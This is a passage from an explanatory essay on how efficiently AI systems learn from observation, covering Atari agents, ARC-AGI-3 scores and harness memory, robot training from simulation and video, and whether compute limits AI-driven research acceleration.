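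The early gains here were much larger than in language. DeepMind's program DQN, published in 2015, typically trained on 200 million frames, or more than five weeks of continuous play. In 2021 a team reported that its program EfficientZero performed about as well after two hours of play, with a five-hundredth of the data. EfficientZero learned to predict what would happen in a game and used those predictions to plan, so it did much of its practice without the game.

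Recent progress has been more modest. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, started from BBF, a 2023 program that estimates the value of each possible move without learning to simulate the game. In their tests, BBF updated its network twice for every step of play, eight times as often as DQN, so it learned more from each observation. They averaged the estimates of five copies, which reduces the effect of chance errors when data are scarce.

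| Version | Parameters | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 1 | 0.84 |
| One enlarged network | 210 million | 14 times | 0.72 |
| Five networks combined | 195 million | 8 times | 0.96 |

Each score is the average of the middle half of all results, so it leaves out the games the agents played best and worst. Eight times the compute raised the score by about 14%, and the ensemble beat the single network in only 15 of the 26 games. The enlarged network used even more compute and did worse, probably because it overfitted. Feigenbaum and colleagues did not tune the number of networks and ran every version with fewer updates than BBF's best setting, so even this method might be able to score higher.

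### Learning a game with no instructions

Atari agents play the same game for two hours, whereas an agent in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, starts each game without having seen it before or being told the rules or the goal. Chollet helped design the benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It has to find out what the actions do, guess how to win, and carry out a plan. On later levels, it has to combine what it learned on earlier ones.

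The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people take. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the designers rank the people who completed it by how few actions they used, and take the person in the middle (or just above it) as the baseline. If that person needs *h* actions and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for the level is

$$S=\left(\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2.$$

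An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. Only moves in the game count as actions. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, the benchmark heavily penalises unguided exploration but does not penalise reasoning. It therefore comes close to measuring how much an agent learns per observation when it can reason as much as it likes without lowering its score.

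Humans can solve every game in the sense that the designers required at least two of each game's ten testers to complete it. A typical person may well fail at some of them.

The scores rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | official, as rescored | 0.50% |
| by July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official | 30.2% |
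| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The official tests stop an agent once it has used about five times as many actions as the human baseline, so any level it finishes earns at least about 4%. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.50%, so it must have finished almost no levels. Astra's average of 62.7% probably combines some levels that it played well with others that it never completed. If it had instead finished every level with the same relative efficiency, that score would correspond to about 26% more actions than the human baseline.

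ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the 62.7% result at $26,000, or about $470 for each of the 55 games in that test set. People complete most of the games in a few minutes. Astra came close to using observations as efficiently as people do, but the computation was very expensive.

### What the model remembers

The two Astra scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory during a long session. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported the same two scores at the end of October.

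In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) drew attention to memory. It describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when two settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and use summaries of older material. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reported an overall score of 38.3% with both settings on. It calls this a tripling, but 38.3% is nearly five times the official 7.8%, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

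An agent that discovers that a switch opens a door, and then forgets, has to use more moves to discover it again. Better memory reduces the number of observations the agent needs without making each observation more informative. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% thus mostly reflects how well Astra could use observations it had already made.

Chollet considers such settings fair if every customer can use them, they were not developed for the benchmark, and companies report the settings and the cost. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. The designers found that one such harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. They infer that the model could read the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception matters more than planning. On either account, the model had the information on the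 screen but failed to use it.

A larger doubt is how much Opus 5 relied on prior knowledge. Anthropic developed it after the format of the ARC-AGI-3 games became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar puzzles could explain part of its jump in score, though nobody has shown that this happened. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

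ARC Prize credits better reasoning for the jump, and both explanations may be partly right. In Chollet's formula, knowledge of similar games increases the priors, so a high score that depends on it is weaker evidence of efficient learning. The score is not adjusted for this. Academic work is also limited because the private games are not generally available. *Schema* (2026), for example, describes an agent that learns games by writing programs that imitate them, but tests it on the 25 public games, whose scores ARC Prize does not accept as a measure of progress.

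### Better methods or better data

A sceptic could accept that models have improved but still argue that most past gains credited to algorithms came from better data. ARC Prize's own analysis, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives this view some support. It argues that reasoning models work well only in fields that their training data cover and where a computer can check the answers exactly. If so, companies have improved their models largely by collecting knowledge and building practice tasks, one field at a time.

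The fixed-data experiments count against the strongest version of this claim, since they found gains of four to thirteen times without changing the training text. In the mathematics experiment, better methods raised the score by ten percentage points with 4 billion tokens, while adding the other 69 billion tokens under the old settings raised it by less than nine. EfficientZero also learned from the same kind of game screens as DQN and needed 500 times less data. But these experiments are small, and leading companies change their data, methods and compute together. The experiments don't establish what share of past progress came from data, so the leading models could still have improved mostly because of data.

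Better data can come from new observations, such as recordings a company hires lawyers to make of how they negotiate, or from inference. A company relies on inference when it uses a model to pick the most instructive pages from a billion old ones, or to write practice problems based on them. The model that learned from another model's text got better data only through inference. So even if better data caused progress, access to the world may not have been the limit.

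### How much room for improvement is left

Known methods can learn from 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child hears and reads, what ordinary training learns from 1.3 billion. At this scale, then, ordinary training misses most of what its text could teach. A leading model trains on about 200,000 times as many words as a child encounters, and the thirteenfold gain covers about a fifth of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Inefficient training explains only part of the remainder, because the model learns much that the child does not, and the child has inherited priors and learns through its senses as well as from words.

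These measurements give only a lower limit on the room for improvement. A curve that flattens at a thirteenfold gain shows the limit of one method, and nobody can calculate how well an ideal learner would do with the same text. No published work has tested whether these gains persist at the scale of the largest models, where a thirteenfold gain would require reading trillions of tokens hundreds of times.

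As Reed argues, greater efficiency also cannot supply data that do not exist, so an agent may have to make its own attempts. These are easy to make in text and games. ARC-AGI-3 even pauses while a model thinks and lets it undo some of its moves. A robot has to act while things around it keep moving, and it cannot undo some actions, such as spilling water.

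## Robots: learning from simulation and from the physical world

Robots are the most direct test of how far reasoning can replace observation, because every physical attempt takes time and may break something. Cotra and Narayanan agreed that transfer would be important evidence in their dispute. Roboticists can measure transfer by training a robot on simulations or recordings, then counting how many hours of practice it needs for a new physical task and how often it succeeds.

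### Training in a simulator

Suppose an engineer wants a robot arm to push a block so that it slides across a table and stops on a mark 15 centimetres away. She can do most of the training in simulation:

1. She builds a simulator, a program that calculates how the arm and the block move.
2. She makes the program vary at random whatever she is unsure of, such as the friction, the weight of the block and the delay in the motors. Roboticists call this domain randomisation.
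3. She trains the robot's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, on thousands of simulated tables at once.
4. She loads the policy onto the real robot and tests it.
5. She uses the real results to correct the simulator, or trains the policy further on them directly.

A block that starts at speed *v* slides a distance

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where *μ* measures the friction and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the engineer knows only that *μ* lies between 0.3 and 0.4. A policy that always assumes 0.35 will send the block 17.5 centimetres on the most slippery table and 13.1 on the roughest. A policy with a memory can do better, because it has practised on every table in the range. If its first real push goes 17.5 centimetres, it can make the next one about 7% slower and hit the mark. Practice in the simulator prepared the policy to use that observation,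 but the robot still had to make it. If the real friction is 0.6, the simulated practice may not have prepared the policy at all.

### The data processing inequality

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what any simulator can add. Let *W* be an unknown fact about the world, such as the table's friction. Let *D* be the engineer's data, *B* her background knowledge and other assumptions, and *S* everything the simulator produces. If the simulator uses only *D*, *B* and random numbers that have nothing to do with *W*, then

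$$I(W;S)\le I(W;D,B).$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, a simulation contains no more information about the world than the data and assumptions that went into it. Its output can reveal only what follows from them, because anyone who has them could run the simulation.

Suppose the friction has 16 equally likely values, so the engineer needs four bits of information to identify the right one. A real push that narrows them down to two provides three bits. A million simulated pushes based on that result cannot provide the last bit, but another real push might.

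Simulation still helps because the engineer needs a policy as well as facts. A good policy follows largely from the laws of motion and the robot's design, but finding it takes computation, as it did with AlphaZero's chess. Training in a simulator does that computation, turning facts the engineer couldn't use directly into a skill for the robot.

Her assumptions also include several centuries of physics, so the robot doesn't have to rediscover it. But they may include mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit them. If simulated fingers can sink slightly into a solid object, for example, the robot may learn a grip that works only in the simulator.

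### Why walking is easier than handling

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, writes in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that simulated data work well for robots that fly, walk or even do backflips, but are notoriously unreliable for teaching robots to handle objects. Handling an object involves changing contacts between its surfaces and the gripper, tiny deformations, and friction that depends on microscopic roughness. These are very hard to measure and model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

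A simple calculation shows how sensitive a grip can be. Two fingers that each press with a force *F* can hold a glass of weight *G* only if

$$2\mu F\ge G.$$

To hold a glass weighing 3 newtons (about 300 grams), each finger has to press with 3.75 newtons if the glass is dry and the friction coefficient *μ* is 0.4, or with 7.5 newtons if it is wet and *μ* is 0.2. A robot that presses with 5 newtons will carry the glass when it is dry but drop it when it is wet. Pressing harder every time would crush a paper cup.

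A walking robot depends on friction too, but after a small slip of one foot it often has time to correct its next step. The engineer also knows the weight of the robot's legs and the strength of its motors, which stay the same wherever it walks, whereas a kitchen robot keeps handling new objects. Soft objects are even harder to model. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a towel modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500.

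This difficulty comes partly from a shortage of observations, because nobody has measured the friction of every cup, and partly from a shortage of computing power and good methods for simulating contact. A robot with sensitive fingers could avoid some of both problems by feeling a cup begin to slip.

### Practising inside a learned model

A robot can also learn a simulator from its own experience. This simulator, called a world model, is usually a neural network that predicts the outcome of each action the robot might take. In the Dreamer method, the robot acts and stores what it observes, and a computer uses these observations to improve the world model. The computer then trains the policy on sequences that the model generates, and the robot uses the improved policy to collect new data for correcting the model.

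*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) tested learning with a world model on four physical robots. A four-legged one started on its back, without a simulator, demonstrations or earlier experience. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and was walking after about an hour. In that hour it carried out about 72,000 actions, while its policy trained on batches of about 16,000 actions imagined with the world model. An established algorithm without a world model learned only to roll over in the same time. When the researchers then pushed the robot with a pole, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

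This is good evidence that inference can replace practice, although the published learning curve comes from a single run. The researchers also supplied useful priors by rewarding the robot first for being upright, then for holding its joints in a standing position, and finally for moving forward.

Learning to handle objects took longer, with a robot arm needing eight hours to learn to move balls between two bins at 2.5 a minute. Wu and colleagues describe this rate as close to what people achieved with a joystick. Two other algorithms learned only to pick up a ball and drop it back into the same bin. Besides contact, this task differed from the previous one because the arm had to find the balls in camera images and received a reward only when it grasped or dropped one.

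### Borrowing experience from video

These robots learned from scratch, but most newer systems first learn from video, which is plentiful but usually lacks a record of the motor commands a robot would need. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model trained first on internet video from a collection of more than a million hours. The researchers then trained it to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements, using less than 62 hours of robot recordings that weren't labeled by task or success.

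To move an object, the arm receives pictures of the goal. The model imagines the results of many possible movements and chooses the one that should bring the scene closest to the picture. The arm makes that movement, looks again and repeats the process. The researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations:

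| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot training | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Octo learned from over a million robot recordings and V-JEPA 2 from only 23,000, so the video probably replaced much of the robot experience. But the methods also differ, and the trials are few. Oddly, the arm did better at moving the box than at merely grasping it, perhaps because the two tests used different goal pictures. The researchers also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well.

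Planning was the slow part of this experiment. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, and an attempt to pick up and place an object involved 18 movements, so planning took nearly five minutes per attempt. With a competing world model that generated full video, planning took four minutes per movement and more than an hour per attempt.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, went further and restricted practice to the model. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced people find a diamond in about 20 minutes. Practice inside the model led to higher success rates than imitating the recordings alone, and it helped most with the hardest items. The agent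 became more skilled without any new information about the game, which is consistent with the inequality.

They also tested how many hours of the recordings need to include the players' key presses and mouse movements. With these for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model achieved 85% or 100% of the possible improvement in predicting the effects of actions, depending on the measure. With 10 hours, it achieved 53% or 75%. If this carried over to robots, most of their training data could be ordinary video. But Minecraft's physics is much simpler than a kitchen's, and Hafner and colleagues used robot recordings only to generate video, so they did not measure a physical robot's success rate.

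### Half an hour with a new robot

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces DreamZero, a single model for video and movement. It starts from a video-generating program and learns to generate the robot's next movements along with a short video of their results. After each movement, it replaces the generated video with real camera footage so that its errors do not accumulate.

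NVIDIA researchers trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings from one kind of two-armed robot in 22 places such as homes and shops. On ten tasks absent from those recordings, including ironing and untying shoelaces, it completed an average of 39.5% of the work, counting partly finished tasks, compared with 16.3% for the best competing model. On a different robot, DreamZero completed 49% of the work on unfamiliar tasks but fully finished only 22.5% of its attempts.

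Another 12 minutes of video of people doing the tasks raised average progress on nine of them from 38% to 54%, and 20 minutes of video of a different robot raised it to 55%. Neither video included motor commands. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight to ten percentage points, so the improvement is promising but not firmly established.

Ye and colleagues then adapted the model to a robot it had never controlled, using 55 demonstrations totaling about 30 minutes. The new robot could follow instructions to pick up objects that were not in the demonstrations, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. It had two arms and grippers much like those of the first robot, so half an hour may not be enough for a robot with a very different body.

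The model was at first far too slow to control a robot, taking 5.7 seconds for each batch of movements. Better software and newer hardware reduced this to 0.15 seconds. Some of the speedup made the robot less successful at its tasks. In a test of clearing a table, the fastest version completed 74% of the work and a slower one 83%.

### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg's August 2025 article in Science Robotics estimates how much data robots lack. He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large model. The largest comparable set of robot recordings he knew of contained about one year of data and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

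The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Robots need as much data as models of text and images do.
- An hour of robot data is worth the same as an hour of reading.
- Only recordings that combine video with robot movements count.
- People keep collecting them at the same rate.

The last of these has already failed, if we accept recordings of human hands as a substitute for robot data. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist claimed to have 270,000 hours (31 years) of recordings and to be adding 10,000 hours a week. That is nearly 60 years of data each year. At that rate, closing Goldberg's gap would take about 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about eleven years.

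The other assumptions are harder to test. People become good with their hands in less than twenty years, so a learner with the right priors evidently does not need 100,000 years. Goldberg thinks online video is of little use because nobody can recover precise three-dimensional movements from it. *V-JEPA 2* and DreamZero avoid part of this problem by learning what tends to happen from video and how to make it happen from robot data. Their modest success rates suggest that his point about precision still matters.

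Goldberg expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually. He treats the timing as an open question and does not predict that it will take that long. In the meantime, he recommends combining learned models with what he calls "Good Old-Fashioned Engineering", such as explicit geometry and motion planning, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data while they do it. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which follows this approach. The Robot Report contrasts his view with those of Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who expect humanoid robots to be capable of surgery or household service within a few years.

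On the same day, the journal published a debate on the subject, *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a conference session in Atlanta that May. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* includes the judgment that the field will probably need both data and models, but that it is unsettled which will lead, and when. In a reply, *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blogger argues that access to data is changing robotics whether or not data will "solve" it.

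### What the robot companies report

The boldest reply came from Generalist. A heading in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the announcement of November 2025, declares that robotics is "No Longer Limited By Data". The company reports that a model's error in predicting the next movement falls with the amount of training data *D* according to a power law,

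$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where *D*ₖ, written with a subscript *c* in the formula, and *α* are constants fitted to the results. With an *α* of 0.3, halving the error takes ten times as much data, and with 0.1 it takes about a thousand times as much.

Generalist's own figures do not support the heading very well. Its models reached their highest success rates, up to 99%, with the full training data and more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves, a hundred times the 5.6 hours in its smaller test. Its computers could process almost seven years of recordings a day, about forty times as fast as it was collecting new ones. Generalist still has good reason to want more data, and it said that its collection was accelerating.

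Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, claims a large reduction in the data needed for each task. The company first trained the model on half a million hours of people's activities, recorded with wearable devices, and no robot data at all. About one hour of robot data per task then gave these success rates:

| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
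| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist's headline averages of 19%, 64% and 99% match the results on these three tasks. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on everything it has tried. The two models also differ in their training methods and computing power, so the extra recordings cannot account for all of the improvement.

In August, Generalist announced that GEN-1.5 could attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. Li's Chinese-language article *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (2026) describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush and then did it with a banana instead. Li points out that such a short demonstration cannot teach a robot how to grasp. It only indicates what to do, and Generalist compares it to reminding the model of something it almost knows.

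Physical Intelligence, a rival company, reports a different kind of transfer in *π0.7* (2026): a pair of heavy industrial arms folded laundry although the training data contained no examples of those arms doing so. The arms reportedly succeeded as often as expert operators who had learned the task on a smaller robot and were controlling the heavy arms for the first time. Those operators averaged 375 hours of experience, so the result is impressive if outsiders can confirm it.

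The same model could not finish cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single instruction, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company later used several rounds of this coaching to train the robot to do the task without help. The company had collected no demonstrations of the full task, but a search of its training data found two recordings of robots closing air fryers. The model could also have learned about air fryers from the internet, since it builds on Google's Gemma 3, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. There is so much training data that even the company struggles to establish how new a task is.

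### More hours or more variety?

Research papers support the claim that more data help robots learn. *UniWAM* (2026) compared models trained on 250 to 5,000 hours of recordings. Prediction errors fell steadily with each doubling of the data, and success on physical robots rose as the errors fell. Adding recordings of people hindered learning when the dataset was small but helped when it was large. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) tested larger models and more data, up to about 20,000 hours, and recommends giving priority to collecting large and varied datasets.

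These curves need careful reading because accurate predictions do not guarantee successful movements. *RoboJEPA* (2026), for example, used results from small world models to forecast the prediction errors of models with up to 8 billion parameters. The forecasts were good, but they do not show how often a robot would succeed.

Variety matters as well as quantity. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which robots succeeded more often in new places when their training data covered more environments and objects, while further demonstrations in the same places soon added little. A company can therefore gain less from a thousand more hours of demonstrations in its own laboratory than from access to a hundred different kitchens.

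### Learning from robots at work

Robots that do useful work can provide varied data without anyone paying separately to collect it. The data then improve the robots, a loop that Goldberg calls a "data flywheel" and that Narayanan and Kapoor described for self-driving cars. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages, at about seven seconds per package. Although the data come from many attempts at much the same job, the company has used them to teach its machines a rather different skill, stacking packages. Waymo's robot taxis have similarly progressed to merging onto highways. Both companies rely on people to help when a machine has trouble.

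A fleet can greatly shorten the wait for rare events. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million hours of driving, a single car that never stopped would take 114 years on average to encounter it, but a thousand such cars would take six weeks. Checking that a new version of the software has solved the problem takes longer. The thousand cars would have to drive for about four months without an incident before the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million hours. If the company then changes the software substantially, it may have to start again.

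Simulation can shorten these rounds, because engineers can replay a recorded near-miss with the new software. But the replay contains only what the car recorded and what the engineers assume about the other drivers. If the new software brakes earlier than the car did, the recording doesn't show how the driver behind would have reacted.

Driving models also improve with scale. *Physical AI* reports that, with more compute, models trained on 500,000 hours of driving made smaller errors and did better in tests where their own driving affected what happened next. The best model size grew one and a half times as fast as the amount of data. But *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that existing scaling studies mostly measure improvement before a robot goes to work or during a single attempt. They do not measure how much a working robot's experience reduces the practice it needs for its next task, which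 would be the best evidence that its ability to learn is growing.

### How much practice a new skill needs

Robots need less physical data than before to learn a new skill, at least when it is related to skills in the training data. *Physical AI* cites a 2026 study of dexterous handling in which earlier training on many tasks cut the data needed for a new one to between a third and a fifth of what was needed without it. The people judging the real robots did not know which model they were watching. Results were mixed when the models had no practice on the new task. Generalist claims that GEN-1 needs a tenth of the data GEN-0 did, but only "in some tests". Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) claims that the company's latest model learns new tasks from less data, but gives no figure.

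The total amount of data is rising at the same time, because the savings depend on enormous datasets collected beforehand. If half a million hours of earlier recordings reduced the practice for each skill from ten hours to one, it would take about 56,000 skills for the hours saved to exceed the hours recorded. The company may still benefit much sooner, because an hour with a wearable device is cheaper than an hour with a robot, and because many people can record at once. A customer who wants one new skill waits only for the hour of practice.

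The savings also depend on how exact the work has to be. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) measured how many demonstrations, *N*, robots needed for inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball. If *P* is the error the task allows, the results follow

$$N=N_0\,e^{k/(P-c)},$$

where *N*₀, *k* and *c* are constants for a given task and success rate. As the permitted error approaches *c*, the amount of data needed grows without limit. For illustration, suppose *k* is 4 millimetres and *c* is 1 millimetre. Tightening the permitted error from 5 millimetres to 3 then takes 2.7 times as many demonstrations, but tightening it from 5 to 1.5 takes about 1,100 times as many. A tenfold gain in efficiency would easily pay for the first improvement and would barely dent the second. A better sensor or gripper might do more, if it lowered *c*.

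## Whether AI research needs observations from outside the computer

A robot learning to insert a peg has to wait for its arm to move, but an AI system looking for a better way to learn studies only software, which it can run inside the data centre. If it can improve its ability to learn this way, slow physical experiments would still limit its knowledge of the world and its skill with objects, but they might not limit the kind of growth that Good's argument depends on. But AI researchers also run experiments, which take time and money.

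### Training runs as experiments

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more if its training text went from easy to hard. She can't tell by thinking whether this is true, so she tests it:

1. She trains two small models that differ only in the order of the text.
2. She compares their errors on text that neither has seen.
3. She repeats the comparison with different random starting values, to check that the difference was not luck.
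4. She tries models ten and then a hundred times as large, because some improvements disappear with size.
5. If the advantage lasts, her company uses the new order for its next full-size model and finds out whether it works there as well.

Each training run is an experiment on a learning method, and it needs no contact with the world beyond the text the company already has. The result follows entirely from the program, the text and the starting values, so a reasoner with unlimited time could work it out without running anything. Davidson notes in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that an infinite supply of AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, but that this is not feasible in practice. Real researchers have to run the program, so they need compute (the computing power for training, running and testing AI systems) for their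 experiments, much as medical researchers need access to cells and patients.

Experiments use most of this compute. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth paid for the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, synthetic data and similar work. Epoch AI put the projected total for 2025 at about $9 billion.

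Compute is easier to get than most kinds of access to the world. The same chips can test very different ideas, many small experiments can run at once, and a failed run harms nobody. But training still takes time. According to Epoch AI, the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and companies have economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months. A company can shorten a run by using more chips, but this requires more manufacturing and electricity. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up the growth of compute would require dramatic economic changes. AI research therefore still depends on the physical world, but more for computers than for data.

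### What researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much thinking, while compute for experiments kept growing at its recent rate. The interviewees first considered a real project of theirs that had taken at least a month, and then the whole field.

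Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so more thinking would not help enormously. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, and they stressed that these estimates were very uncertain.

This range covers much of the dispute about compute. If 900 times as much thinking doubles the pace of research, then *ρ* is −1 in the production function from the models of thinking and observing, with equal weights, and still more thinking would add almost nothing. If it speeds research up twentyfold, *ρ* is about −0.07, and more thinking alone could raise the pace to at most roughly 20,000 times today's.

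The researchers disagreed about how much more people could learn from each experiment by thinking better. One thought that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much they could improve. Another expected a large gain from never running an experiment whose question later turns out to be misguided. They agreed more about small experiments, in which writing the code usually takes longer than running it, so automated programmers could run many more of them. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved their smaller predecessors.

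Another researcher doubted that all AI research can be done inside the computer. Work on robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors needs real-world data to confirm that a method works, and those data would arrive extremely slowly compared with the thinking. The researcher suggested using the extra thinking to design laboratories that give faster physical feedback.

Forethought acknowledges that five people from the interviewers' professional networks are a small and biased sample, and that they probably represent researchers who expect fast progress. The five were also guessing about a company unlike any that existed.

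### Can thinking make up for fixed compute?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the sceptical case. Earlier Epoch AI work had found that an explosion driven by software alone was about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only input. But *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, also from Epoch AI, had already warned that experiments probably play a big part too. If effort and experiments complement each other, progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up only until experiments run short. The AI then needs more chips, which means working through the whole supply chain that produces them.

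Epoch AI offers three pieces of evidence:

- Among the kinds of software it studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year.
- If AI research resembled American manufacturing, where the estimated *ρ* is about −0.4, an explosion would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold.
- Programmers have automated much of their own work for decades, for example by writing reusable libraries, without any dramatic acceleration in science.

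The institute rightly calls this evidence low in quality. The number of researchers has also grown quickly, so the matching growth rates don't show which input was responsible. Libraries automated only part of the job, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if machines did all of it. Still, the institute concludes that people should treat an explosion driven by software alone as unlikely unless they have better evidence for one.

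Davidson's main reply is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Software progress then increases both inputs, including the one held fixed in the sceptical argument.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't let a company run more of them. If the largest run uses a third of a company's chips for three months, the company can fit in only three such runs in that time, however good its algorithms are. Davidson objects that, if this were right, progress should have slowed over the past ten years. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress did not slow. This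 is a good objection to the claim that progress depends only on the number of large experiments. It is weaker against the claim that they matter, because many more researchers joined the field over the same years and could have made up for the loss.

Some historical evidence supports the sceptic. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances in algorithms and ran small tests of its own. It found that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from smaller versions. But researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to look for ideas that need only a little, so the record may partly reflect which ideas they chose to pursue.

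Davidson also thinks the sceptics' values of *ρ* imply absurdly low ceilings. He thinks trillions of superintelligent researchers could make progress at least ten times as fast as today, because they could improve every part of the process, stop failing experiments early and think of better ideas. They would also need only one route to succeed. If they could not run enough large experiments, they could work on the software around a model, or on methods that small experiments can test. Ord expects such fast routes to run out of improvements. Davidson's best guess for *ρ* is between −0.2 and 0, at which 900 times as much thinking would speed up progress 10 to 30 times. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could, in under a year, match the effect of 100,000 times as much training compute.

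A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* points out that in the 13 years after the image-recognition program AlexNet, compute for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold, while human labour grew perhaps a thousand- or ten-thousand-fold. The commenter argues that if compute and labour were very poor substitutes, they could hardly have stayed in balance. Either compute was so scarce at the start that extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing, or it is now so plentiful that extra researchers would speed up progress enormously. The commenter finds the first possibility hard to believe, and Davidson's argument depends on the second.

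### An attempt to measure it

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to replace these intuitions with data. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of compute fell sharply over this period, while wages did not. A company that can easily use compute in place of people should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should keep the amount per employee the same.

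The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The first estimate of *σ* was 2.58. At that value, companies use six times as much compute per employee when relative wages double, so compute and labor can easily replace each other.

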